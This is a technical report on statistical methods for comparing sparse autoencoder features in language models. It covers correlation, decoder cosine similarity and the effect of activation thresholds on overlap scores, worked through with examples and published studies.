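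Leaving out first tokens is a sensible precaution, but it isn't always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the share of activation variance along a single direction from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7 per cent. A more general check is to find the few tokens that contribute most to $S_{xy}$ and recompute the correlation without them.

### Only a linear relation counts

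Two features can respond to the same subject and still have a modest correlation if they activate most strongly on different examples of it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) matched each SAE feature from Pythia, a transformer, with its most correlated feature from Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, over 1 million tokens. The pairs with a correlation close to 1 were mostly very simple features that fired on individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word prefix. Most pairs of more complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The two features in these pairs often had the same theme but were stronger on different examples.

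Wang and colleagues first noticed from reading examples that more complex features tended to have lower correlations. They then had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from the ten examples on which it was most active, and found the same pattern. A higher correlation therefore did not always mean that features were closer in meaning. A researcher who used a single cut-off for all features would accept simple features more readily than complex ones.

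### The score depends on the text

The correlation between two features' activations depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose that 1 per cent of a corpus is French, and that two features each fire on half of the French tokens, independently of each other, and never on other text. If each feature has the same strength whenever it fires, their correlation is about 0.50 over the whole corpus but 0 on the French text alone. The correlation of 0.50 is mostly due to both features being inactive outside French, and the correlation of 0 shows that their activations have nothing else in common.

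A change of topic can have a much smaller effect. Suvorikova and colleagues compared the same small SAEs on children's stories about animals and about families. The average Pearson correlation between paired features was 0.477 on the animal stories and 0.476 on the family stories. The share of features with an uncentred correlation of at least 0.7 to some feature in the other SAE fell from 31 to 29 per cent. Both sets came from the same collection of simple stories, so these results are weak evidence about a larger change, such as from news to code.

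### Why mutual exclusion hardly registers

One might expect two features that never fire together to have a strongly negative correlation. For sparse features this is impossible. If the features never fire together, every product $x_t y_t$ is zero, so the covariance is $-\bar{x}\bar{y}$. It can't be any lower, because activations are never negative. With fixed strengths and firing rates $p$ and $q$, the correlation is then

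$$r_{\min} = -\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

When both rates equal $p$, this simplifies to $-p/(1-p)$. Two features that never fire together have a correlation of −1 if each fires on half of all tokens, since one fires exactly when the other doesn't. If each fires on 1 per cent of tokens, the correlation is $-0.01/0.99$, or about −0.01.

Variation in activation strength brings the lowest possible correlation even closer to zero. At the firing rates of A and B, it would be −0.014 if each feature always fired at the same strength, but it is −0.008 with their actual activations.

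Features for different days of the week almost never fire together, but their correlation would be about the same as that of two unrelated features. A negative correlation can indicate exclusion, but establishing this takes a lot of text. For independent features, the correlation varies between samples by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it takes about 40,000 independent tokens before −0.01 is two standard errors from zero. That is slightly more than the 30,000 tokens needed to establish exclusion from a Jaccard overlap of zero at the same firing rates.

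### How many joint firings are enough?

If two features fire rarely, and each has the same strength every time it fires, their correlation is close to $k/\sqrt{n_A n_B}$, where $k$ is the number of joint firings and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the two firing counts. If joint firings were independent events, $k$ would vary between samples by about $\sqrt{k}$. The relative error of a weak correlation would then be about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 32 per cent for 10 joint firings, 10 per cent for 100 and 5 per cent for 400.

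Uneven activation strengths make the estimate less stable, because the tokens with the strongest activations contribute most to it. A and B fire together on eight tokens, but the sum of their products varies about as much as it would with six equally strong joint firings. In the extreme case, two features that each fire once in the sample, on the same token, have a correlation of 1.

Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious. By the calculation above, ten is a lenient minimum, and about a hundred would be safer. If two features each fire once in 2,200 tokens and share a fifth of their firings, it would take about 1.1 million tokens to observe a hundred joint firings. If each fired once in a million tokens, it would take 500 million.

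Published sample sizes vary a hundredfold. Wang and colleagues used 1 million tokens, Balcells and colleagues 10 million, and Bricken and colleagues about 41 million. Of two studies of neurons, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used 5 million. Neurons need less text than SAE features because they have a nonzero value on almost every token.

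Gurnee and colleagues also set a baseline for best matches. They replaced the other model's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons, repeated the search, and subtracted the best correlation they found from the original one. A search over SAE features needs a similar baseline, for the same reason that a best Jaccard match does.

Features fire in bursts within a document, so token counts also overstate the amount of evidence. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole documents at random, with replacement, and recomputing the scores.

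Even this fails if the sample contains none of the documents that matter. In one of their simulations, a rare type of document made up 0.5 per cent of the text and had a large effect on the results. With 64 documents, 145 of 200 samples missed it, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true values only 27.5 per cent of the time. With 4,096 documents, they did so 93.5 per cent of the time.

### The check with 100 million tokens

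Balcells and colleagues tested whether 10 million tokens were enough by recomputing the correlations with 100 million. The two sets of results agreed on 97.7 per cent of the undefined entries, and the mean absolute difference between corresponding scores was 0.00019. They concluded that the larger sample made a negligible difference.

That is good evidence about the typical pair, but the typical pair has a correlation near zero in both samples. With 24,576 features in each layer, the average covers up to 604 million pairs. Suppose the correlations of each feature with its 25 closest counterparts in the next layer were all wrong by 0.19, and every other correlation was exactly right. The mean absolute difference would still be about 0.00019. Balcells and colleagues set all scores below 0.1 to zero before building their graph of related features, so its links depend on the small minority of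 pairs with higher scores, and errors in those pairs would barely change this average.

The agreement on undefined entries is also inconclusive. A correlation is undefined when at least one of the two features never varies in the sample, so the 97.7 per cent figure mainly reflects which features were silent in both samples. Balcells and colleagues describe these entries as pairs that never fired together, but such a pair has a defined, slightly negative correlation as long as both features fire somewhere. A more useful test would take the pairs with a correlation above 0.1 in either sample, group them by their number of joint firings, and report the difference between the samples for each group.

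## What does decoder cosine similarity measure?

Unlike Jaccard overlap and Pearson correlation, decoder cosine similarity ignores activations. It is the cosine of the angle between two features' decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

Decoder cosine similarity is 1 if two features' decoder directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When every decoder direction has length 1, the score is the dot product. Decoder directions are weights that stay fixed after training, so computing the score requires no text. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu et al., 2024) used it to trace how features split, by finding, for each feature in a larger SAE, the feature in a smaller SAE with the most similar decoder direction.

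If the cosine between the decoder vectors of features $i$ and $j$ is positive, its square is the largest share of $i$'s contribution, measured by squared length, that $j$ could reproduce if $i$ were removed from the SAE. That share is 81 per cent for a cosine of 0.9 and 25 per cent for a cosine of 0.5.

Decoder cosine takes little compute, has no sampling noise, and is available even for features that fire too rarely for a reliable correlation. However, it is exact only for the SAE being measured. Few training examples shape the direction of a rare feature, so a second training run could produce a different cosine.

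### How large is a cosine by chance?

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. We can choose coordinates so that the first direction lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square is $1/n$ on average, and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.036 for GPT-2 Small, where $n$ is 768, and 0.021 for Google's Gemma 2 2B, where $n$ is 2,304.

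As with the other two scores, searching for the best match raises the similarity expected by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one most similar to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.08 with it, four standard deviations above zero. The most similar of the 134 million pairs of these directions has a cosine of about 0.12. With 98,304 directions in 768 dimensions, the two cosines are about 0.16 and 0.23.

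The decoder directions in real dictionaries are far from random. Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B. Its most similar pair of features has a cosine of 0.92, and its most opposed pair has a cosine of −0.99. Some of this structure is meaningful, such as the similar directions of features that split from a common parent, but some arises only because activation vectors vary more along some directions than others. If the decoder directions all lay in a 200-dimensional part of the space but were otherwise random, a feature's nearest neighbor among the 16,384 would have a cosine of about 0.28. The baseline from random directions in the full space is therefore a minimum. A better comparison is with other pairs from the same dictionary, or with random directions that have the same overall spread as the real ones.

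### Similar directions do not imply similar firing

The sample of 1,000 tokens does not determine the cosine between features A and B. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derived how far firing patterns restrict decoder directions in an idealised SAE that minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation. The firing patterns rule out no cosine if two features are sometimes inactive together and each sometimes fires at twice its mean activation or more while the other is inactive. Most sparse features meet this condition, because their means include all the zeros and are therefore low. A's mean activation is 0.037 and B's is 0.032, and each reaches 0.5 on tokens where the other is inactive.

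C and D are different because neither ever fires alone. On five tokens they add $5d_C + 0.5d_D$ to the reconstruction, and on the other five they add $0.5d_C + 5d_D$. The idealised SAE would replace them with one feature for each of these sums. If $d_C$ and $d_D$ are at right angles, the replacement lowers the total activation on each token from 5.5 to about 5.0. The total would stay the same only if they pointed the same way. A similar argument applies when a specific feature fires only where a general one does, and this is Dorrell's explanation of feature absorption.

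Dorrell checked the restriction on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs. So the decoder cosine between two ordinary sparse features is very weak evidence about whether they fire together.

### The score depends on the coordinates

The usual dot product weights all coordinates of the activation vector equally, but the model may not. For example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.6. If we double the second coordinate throughout the layer, and every later component undoes the stretch before using the vector, the model's output stays the same. The feature activations also stay the same if the SAE's encoder undoes the stretch, so Jaccard overlap and Pearson correlation don't change. But the second direction becomes $(0.6, 1.6)$, and the cosine falls to 0.35.

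A more general formula makes this choice explicit:

$$\cos_M(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i^{\top} M d_j}{\sqrt{d_i^{\top} M d_i}\,\sqrt{d_j^{\top} M d_j}}$$

The matrix $M$ gives a weight to each direction, and the ordinary cosine uses the identity matrix. A researcher interested in effects could give more weight to directions that later layers respond to strongly. One interested in typical activations could rescale the space so that activation vectors vary equally in all directions. These choices can rank the same pairs of features differently.

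A component common to all decoder directions also distorts the score. If each direction has a component of 0.3 along one shared direction and is otherwise random, every pair has an expected cosine of 0.09. In Gemma 2 2B, that is more than four standard deviations above chance, although the features have nothing else in common. Subtracting the average decoder direction before computing the cosines removes most of this effect.

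Low cosines can also be misleading when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan consider activation vectors that all lie on a single line and prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly. The cosines between the active features of two such SAEs can all be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, one SAE can use two features that each lie at 80 degrees to the line and lean away from it on opposite sides. When both fire equally, their components perpendicular to the line cancel, so their sum lies on the line. A second SAE can do the same with features that lean at right angles to the first SAE's. Each feature in the first pair then has a cosine of only 0.03 with each feature in the second, even though both pairs reconstruct the same activations.

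### A feature's encoder and decoder directions differ

A feature's encoder weights $w_i$, which determine when it fires, usually resemble its decoder direction $d_i$ only moderately. In a small sample of Gemma Scope features, the average cosine between the two was about 0.72 at layer 10 and 0.75 at layer 20. Individual values ranged from 0.48, for a feature labelled as sadness, to 0.92, for one labelled as coding terminology.

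*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an SAE has a decoder direction that points the right way for a concept, but the feature almost never fires because other features usually have larger pre-activations and TopK selects those instead. Matching the concept to the nearest decoder direction would still count it as found.

Comparing encoder directions as well is an easy precaution, but agreement between the two comparisons doesn't mean that the matched features are close. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pairs features one to one between SAEs trained on more and less data, first by encoder and then by decoder. The two pairings can pick the same partners even when the cosines are only moderate, since they identify the nearest candidate, however far away it is.

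### What a negative cosine means

In most SAEs, activations are never negative, so a feature can move the reconstruction along its decoder direction but not against it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, justify this by arguing that the opposite of a concept's direction often stands for a different or even contradictory concept. This is an assumption of their model. *AbsTopK* (2025) instead introduces an SAE that allows negative activations. It keeps the activations furthest from zero, whatever their sign, so one feature can represent two opposing concepts.

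In an ordinary SAE, a slightly negative cosine, such as −0.03, could easily arise by chance. A clearly negative cosine means that the two features partly cancel when both fire. If the cosine is near −1, they write in nearly opposite directions, and a single feature with signed activations could replace them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such antipodal pairs among dense features, which they define as those that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They gave each feature an antipodality score:

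$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

A partner with cosines of −0.95 for both encoder and decoder gives a score of 0.90, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Two near-copies would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues looked for these and found none. The score rose strongly with firing rate, and most features that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, and at several layers.

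Opposite encoder directions also keep the two features from firing together. If $w_j = -w_i$, the pre-activations $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ and $-w_i \cdot x + b_j$ add up to $b_i + b_j$, so at most one can be positive when that sum is zero or less. The Jaccard overlap is then 0. The Pearson correlation is negative because the features are dense. It is about −0.47 if $w_i \cdot x$ is normally distributed around zero and each feature fires on one side of zero.

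Sun and colleagues tested whether dense pairs are a by-product of training. They removed the directions of the dense features from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, dense features appeared as before. This is good evidence that the model itself has directions that vary on most tokens. One pair accounts for most of the direction along which activations vary most, and others track a token's position in the text or how certain the model is about the next token. However, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features.

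### When is an antipodal pair optimal?

Dorrell derived the conditions for activations that vary along one line. The SAE's constant vector $b$ marks a point on that line. One feature can represent positions above the point, and an opposite feature positions below it. If the reconstruction is nearly perfect, the total activation is the sum of the distances from $b$, which is smallest when $b$ is at the median.

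If more than half of the tokens sit at the lowest position on the line, that position is the median. No token lies below it, so one feature is enough. Otherwise tokens lie on both sides of the median, and the best solution is two features with opposite directions. Each fires on at most half of the tokens, which fits the range of 10 to 50 per cent that earlier work reported for dense features. Even a distant cluster of very high values doesn't justify a third feature.

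Under the theory, the antipodal pairs look like a predictable result of non-negative activations. But the theory applies to an idealised SAE with a penalty on total activation, and Sun and colleagues studied JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which limit activity in other ways. Real dense features also share the space with thousands of other features.

### Do opposite meanings have opposite directions?

In a small test on Gemma Scope, features for opposite concepts did not have the strongly negative average cosine that one might expect. The test used 20 pairs, such as happy and sad, identified from the features' published labels. At layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, their average cosine was close to that of random pairs.

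The most opposed directions had unrelated labels. At layer 10, a feature labelled as "Great" in phrases and titles had a cosine of −0.99 with one for questions and conversions about measurements. At layer 20, a feature for the beginning of a text also had a cosine of −0.99 with one for technical jargon. Unrelated labels were common among the most similar directions too. At layer 10, a feature for weather had a cosine of 0.92 with one for scientific terminology.

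The lack of opposition between antonyms is perhaps the easier result to explain. If the model placed happy and sad at opposite ends of one line, with most tokens in the middle, Dorrell's argument would predict an antipodal pair. The near-random cosines suggest that the model has no such line, or that the SAE splits it up in some other way. Happy and sad are both emotions and occur in similar sentences, so their directions could also share a component that offsets any opposition.

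The most opposed pairs may be antipodal dense features, since their cosines are as extreme as those Sun and colleagues found in the same family of SAEs. This is a conjecture, because the antonym comparison did not include firing rates. Looking up how often these features fire would be a simple test.

Poor labels could also contribute, and for some dense features the two explanations are the same, because no single label can describe a feature well if its meaning changes with the text. Sun and colleagues describe a pair at layer 12 whose meaning seems to change in this way. Its two features followed facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. For 11 such pairs, the researchers amplified one feature while the model wrote, and a language model judged which feature's examples the result resembled. The judge was undecided in at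 most about 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used no labels. They showed two language models the passages on which each feature of a pair fired, without saying how the passages had been paired. The models found no relation between the two sides in 63 per cent of 30 near-antipodal pairs, compared with 65 per cent of random pairings. Better labels alone would therefore probably not reveal antonyms among the near-antipodal pairs.

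This evidence is indirect, since the pairs came from different models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and the researchers did not select them for high firing rates. The judges were also imperfect, recognising a relation only 75 per cent of the time when both sets of passages came from the same side of one feature. And the pairs may have been less opposed than those in Gemma Scope. When Wieciech and colleagues used the two features of a pair to push the model in opposite directions, the effects on its predictions were not opposite. They should have been if the cosines were very close to −1, because adding one direction would then be almost the same as subtracting the other.

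### Comparing directions between layers

Each transformer layer adds its output to a running activation vector, so all layers share the same coordinate system. This makes it possible to compute cosines between decoder directions from different layers, but the direction that represents a concept may change from one layer to the next.

Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by dense features at different layers of Gemma 2 2B. The subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but differed between the two groups. Those of the last few layers differed from both. It is therefore easier to justify comparing features by decoder cosine between layers 12 and 13 than between layers 3 and 15, at least for dense features.

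Dorrell applied the SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small to other layers and found that more feature pairs violated the restriction on firing patterns and cosines the further the layer was from layer 8. A high cosine between features in distant layers can still be good evidence that a direction persists, but a low cosine is weak evidence that the features are unconnected, because the model may represent the same concept with a different direction in each layer.

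### How training bends decoder directions

Even within one layer, a decoder direction may not match the direction the model uses for a concept. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe one cause, which they call hedging: an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts together. They demonstrate it with a one-feature SAE and artificial data containing two concepts whose directions are at right angles.

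When the concepts occurred independently, the feature matched the more common one exactly. The researchers then let the second concept occur only alongside the first, in a fifth of the first concept's appearances. The feature's component of the second concept was then about a quarter as large as its component of the first, because a single direction that has to reconstruct both the first concept alone and the sum of the two has the smallest squared error when that ratio is 0.24, ignoring the SAE's constant vector. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the feature acquired a negative component of the second.

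To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and continued training, then compared the results with the original SAEs trained further on the same text. If an old feature's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature's direction, it should change along that direction once the missing feature is added. Such changes exceeded the random baseline at every width from 128 to 65,536, and were much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. One new feature fired on links to CSS files, which style web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction was for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link such files. The cosine between two features can therefore depend on which other features the dictionary contains.

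The second cause is a badly chosen L0, the average number of features active on a token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from five concepts with directions at right angles to each other. On average, two concepts were present at a time, and one was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The features for the other four concepts each took on a component of the concept they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative.

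This mixing happens because it improves reconstruction. In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Every feature in the trained SAE was mixed. Training with an L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many features remained correct. Lowering L0 to the right value late in training repaired an SAE whose L0 had started too high, but raising it did not fully repair one whose L0 had started too low.

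Mixing gives features common components, so it should raise the cosines between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this as a diagnostic and average the absolute cosine over all pairs in a dictionary of $h$ features:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$$

In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where the SAEs were best at detecting known concepts with a few features. For one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above that point, so the method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one.

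Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and their decoder cosines may partly reflect which concepts occur together in the training text. If so, decoder cosine and Pearson correlation are not fully independent evidence. A comparison of two dictionaries' average cosines is also hard to interpret unless their L0 values are similar.

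## How much does the activation threshold change the result?

Changing the activation threshold can reverse which of two feature pairs has the higher Jaccard similarity. In the sample of 1,000 tokens, when any nonzero activation counts as firing, the similarity is 0.36 for features A and B and 1 for features C and D. All four features have a maximum activation of 5. If a feature must reach 20 per cent of its maximum to fire, the threshold is 1 and activations of 0.5 no longer count. The similarity then becomes 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D.

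| Measure | A and B, above zero | A and B, 20% of maximum | C and D, above zero | C and D, 20% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | −0.005 |
| Necessity | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson | 0.99 | 1 | 0.19 | −0.005 |
| Decoder cosine | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

For the Pearson row, activations below the threshold become zero and the others keep their strength. This barely changes the correlation between A and B. The correlation between C and D comes entirely from tokens on which one is strong and the other weak, so it disappears once the weak activations become zero. A threshold applied after training can't change decoder cosine, which depends only on the SAE's weights.

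The threshold can also change how the two features appear to be related. With a threshold of zero, B looks like a special case of A, but at 20 per cent of the maximum activation, necessity and sufficiency are both 1, so the features look like duplicates.

### When a higher threshold raises the score

The direction of the change depends on whether the weak activations coincide with activations of the other feature. Suppose a higher threshold removes $a$ tokens from the set where both features fire and $b$ tokens from the set where at least one fires. Jaccard rises if $a/b$ is smaller than the old score and falls if it is larger. For A and B, $a/b = 2/16 = 0.125$, which is below the old score of 0.36, so Jaccard rises. For C and D, $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 0, so Jaccard falls.

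Raising the threshold removes weak activations, and the effect on Jaccard depends on what the other feature does on the same token. If the other feature is silent there, removing the weak activation raises the score. If both features are weakly active and both activations are removed, the score falls, unless it is already 1. The score falls most when the other feature is strongly active, because the token leaves the intersection but stays in the union.

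A higher threshold is an improvement only if the weak activations it removes are noise. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that many are. It kept only features whose activation in a given context exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold left fewer features but improved their interpretation scores. However, weak activations can be meaningful. Clarke and colleagues found that a feature for a day of the week fires more strongly on "Friday" than on "Fri". A high threshold could exclude "Fri" and make the feature appear to respond only to the full word.

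### The rules in use

Researchers have used at least seven rules to compare features or measure how common they are. Two of the studies have not appeared earlier in this report. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) matched features between Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, two small language models with different architectures. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) measured how often features of the same SAE fire together.

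| A feature fires when its activation is | Source | Purpose | Reason given with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Nagaraj and colleagues | Jaccard between two models' features | None for this value |
| Above 0.05 | Peng and colleagues | Linking broad features to narrower ones | None |
| Above 1 | Li and colleagues | Joint firing within a block of text | None |
| Above 1.5 | Clarke and colleagues | Jaccard on the same token, for GPT-2 Small | To reduce noise |
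| At least 20% of the feature's maximum | Balcells and colleagues | Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency | Maximum activations vary widely between features |
| Above the median of all positive activations in the SAE | Peng and colleagues | How common each feature is | None |
| Above a level calibrated for each feature | Levinson | Phi on the same token | Firing would otherwise depend on the rest of the batch |

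In the example, thresholds of 1, 1.5, 20 per cent of the maximum and the median all give the same result because they fall between the weak and strong activations. Thresholds of zero and 0.05 keep every activation. Real activations don't fall into two separate groups, so these thresholds would usually give more than two different results.

An activation threshold of zero makes the result depend heavily on the SAE, although it seems the most neutral choice. Nagaraj and colleagues trained their Mamba SAE with a penalty on total activation, which does not directly limit how many features are active. They found the best Jaccard match in Pythia for each of 12,288 Mamba features, and every score was between 0.234 and 0.412. They called a feature aligned if its score was above 0.35, and 99.98 per cent of the features qualified.

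Such a narrow range is surprising because Wang and colleagues, who also matched Mamba features to Pythia features, found some Pearson correlations close to 1. If the SAEs in the newer study give small positive values on a large share of tokens, chance alone could produce the scores. Two independent features that each fire on 55 per cent of tokens have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs. Checking the features' firing rates and repeating the analysis with a higher threshold would show whether the alignment is real.

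### Fixed values, maxima and percentiles

A fixed threshold is stricter for features with small activations. If feature B's activations were a tenth as large, B would never reach a threshold of 1, and its Jaccard overlap with A would fall to 0. Fixing the length of the decoder directions reduces such differences in scale, but activation sizes still vary between models and layers. In one example from Peng and colleagues' study of SAEs for text embeddings, a feature's activations reached only about 0.3, so it would never count as active at a threshold of 1 or 1.5.

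A threshold relative to each feature's maximum solves the scale problem but depends on the single token where that maximum occurs. If the sample gained one token on which A had activation 50 and B had 0, A's threshold would rise from 1 to 10. A would then fire only on the new token, and its overlap with B would fall from 1 to 0.

A feature's maximum activation also tends to grow with the number of times it fires. If positive activations follow an exponential distribution, the expected maximum is 5.2 times their mean after 100 firings and 9.8 times after 10,000. The 20 per cent rule would keep about 35 per cent of the firings in the first case and 14 per cent in the second, so it is stricter for common features and for larger samples. Balcells and colleagues took their maxima from 17.5 million tokens, so repeating the comparison with much less text would probably give lower thresholds. A threshold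 set as a percentage of a high percentile of a feature's positive activations, such as the 99th, would be more stable.

The percentile must be taken over positive activations only, because most SAE features are zero on most tokens. Over all 1,000 tokens of the example, A's 95th percentile is zero. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which uses SAE features to detect attempts to bypass a model's safety training, tests the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of each feature's activations as thresholds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) instead counts a fixed share of inputs as firing, for example the top 5 per cent. This works for neurons, which are nonzero on almost every token, but A's top 5 per cent would include tokens where its activation is zero.

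*ConceptGuard* also tests the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation as a threshold. For A, this threshold is 0.43 with one standard deviation and 0.82 with two. The values for B are similar, so using two standard deviations instead of one raises the overlap between A and B from 0.36 to 1.

Peng and colleagues use a single median as the threshold for the whole SAE. It removes at least half of all positive activations, but a feature whose activations are on a small scale can lose all of its own. They calculate the median on their full set of texts and keep it fixed when they measure the same SAE on two smaller sets. This is good practice because recalculating the threshold for each set could make a feature seem more or less common only because the threshold had changed.

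A researcher can also choose the threshold that works best. To test whether a feature recognises a category such as a country or a species, Peng and colleagues tried every positive activation in one part of the data as a threshold. They chose the threshold with the highest F1, which is the Dice score of the feature and the category, and tested it on the rest of the data. Researchers could use the same method for pairs of features. The separate test data is essential because the best of many thresholds will score well partly by chance.

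### Thresholds inside the SAE

A threshold of zero adds no cutoff beyond the one already in the SAE. In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature's smallest nonzero activation is about equal to its learned threshold. Counting only activations above 1.5 therefore has no effect on a feature with a learned threshold of 2, but it could remove many firings of a feature with a learned threshold of 0.3.

In a TopK SAE, the activation threshold varies from token to token because features compete for the $k$ places. With $k = 1$, no two features could fire together, so every Jaccard overlap between them would be 0. In larger SAEs, the average effect is small. If exactly $k$ of $m$ features fire on each token and all fire equally often, the average phi between them is $-1/(m-1)$, which is −0.016 for 64 features and −0.00005 for 20,480. The effect can be much larger for pairs that tend to compete for the last places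 on the same tokens.

Because BatchTopK selects across a whole batch, the same token can activate a feature in one batch and not in another. This makes joint firing counts hard to reproduce. Levinson replaced the batch rule with a fixed threshold for each feature:

1. Run the SAE on 5 million tokens with the batch rule, and record how often each feature fires.
2. For each feature, find the threshold at which its pre-activation would exceed the threshold equally often. A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 has 5,000 firings, so its threshold lies just below its 5,000th largest pre-activation.
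3. Keep these thresholds, and count firings and joint firings on 35 million new tokens.
4. Calculate phi for each of the roughly 209 million pairs.

Levinson calls this an equal-error-rate procedure. When the two firing rates match, the threshold adds as many firings as it misses. The calibration makes the counts reproducible, but it doesn't remove noise, since it keeps as many firings as the batch rule did. It is also imprecise for very rare features, because a feature that fires once in a million tokens has only about five firings from which to set its threshold.

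### Why rare events have lower correlations

Turning strengths into yes/no records usually lowers a correlation, and the loss grows as firing becomes rarer. The standard illustration uses two variables that follow a joint bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution) with correlation $\rho$. If each variable counts as firing when it is above its median, then

$$\phi = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.5, phi is 0.33. Higher thresholds have no such simple formula, but numerical integration gives these values:

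| Share of tokens above the threshold | Phi | Jaccard | Jaccard if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.053 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

The underlying correlation is 0.5 in every row. Phi and Jaccard both fall as the threshold rises, but the ratio of Jaccard to its chance level grows from 1.5 to more than 50. A researcher could therefore conclude that the relation gets weaker or stronger, depending on whether they compare raw scores or divide by chance.

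Keeping the activation strengths preserves more of the correlation than recording only whether each feature is on or off. Setting values below the median to zero and subtracting the median from the rest gives a Pearson correlation of 0.43, compared with a phi of 0.33 for the on/off values.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with neurons, which fire when their input crosses a threshold. De la Rocha and colleagues (2007), in *Correlation between neural spike trains increases with firing rate*, injected partly shared currents into pairs of cortical neurons. The correlation between the neurons' firing rose with their firing rate, even when the correlation between the currents was held fixed. A difference in correlation between two pairs of neurons may therefore reflect only a difference in how often they fire. The same caution applies to comparisons between pairs of SAE features, and between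 dictionaries of different widths, since features in wider dictionaries fire less often.

If two variables follow a bell curve with a correlation below 1, their extreme values become nearly independent the further out they are. SAE activations need not follow a bell curve. For A and B, phi rises from 0.56 to 1 with the threshold, because their strong activations coincide perfectly. A phi that rises with the threshold therefore means that the features agree more on their strongest tokens than their overall correlation would suggest.

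### What Levinson's phi scores show

Levinson used phi to test a new training method intended to make each feature represent a single concept. A second, smaller SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions, and the main SAE's training loss includes a penalty for directions that are easy to rebuild. In SAEs with 20,480 features for GPT-2 Large, the best version of the method lowered the average absolute phi by 7.5 per cent, from 0.00227 to about 0.00210.

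Levinson argues that a change in firing rates can't explain this, because phi already corrects for them. That is true for independent features, whose phi is zero at any firing rate, but not for other pairs, as the table above shows. About 76 per cent of his pairs had a negative phi, and the median over all pairs was about −0.0005. If two features never fire together, halving both firing rates would roughly halve the absolute value of their phi without making them any more independent. Better evidence for his argument is that both SAEs average 64 active features per token and, he reports, have similar distributions of firing rates.

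The choice of baseline is a bigger concern. Four other SAEs trained without the penalty had an average absolute phi of about 0.00215, and differed by only about 0.00001. Compared with these, the new method reduces phi by about 2 per cent, not 7.5 per cent.

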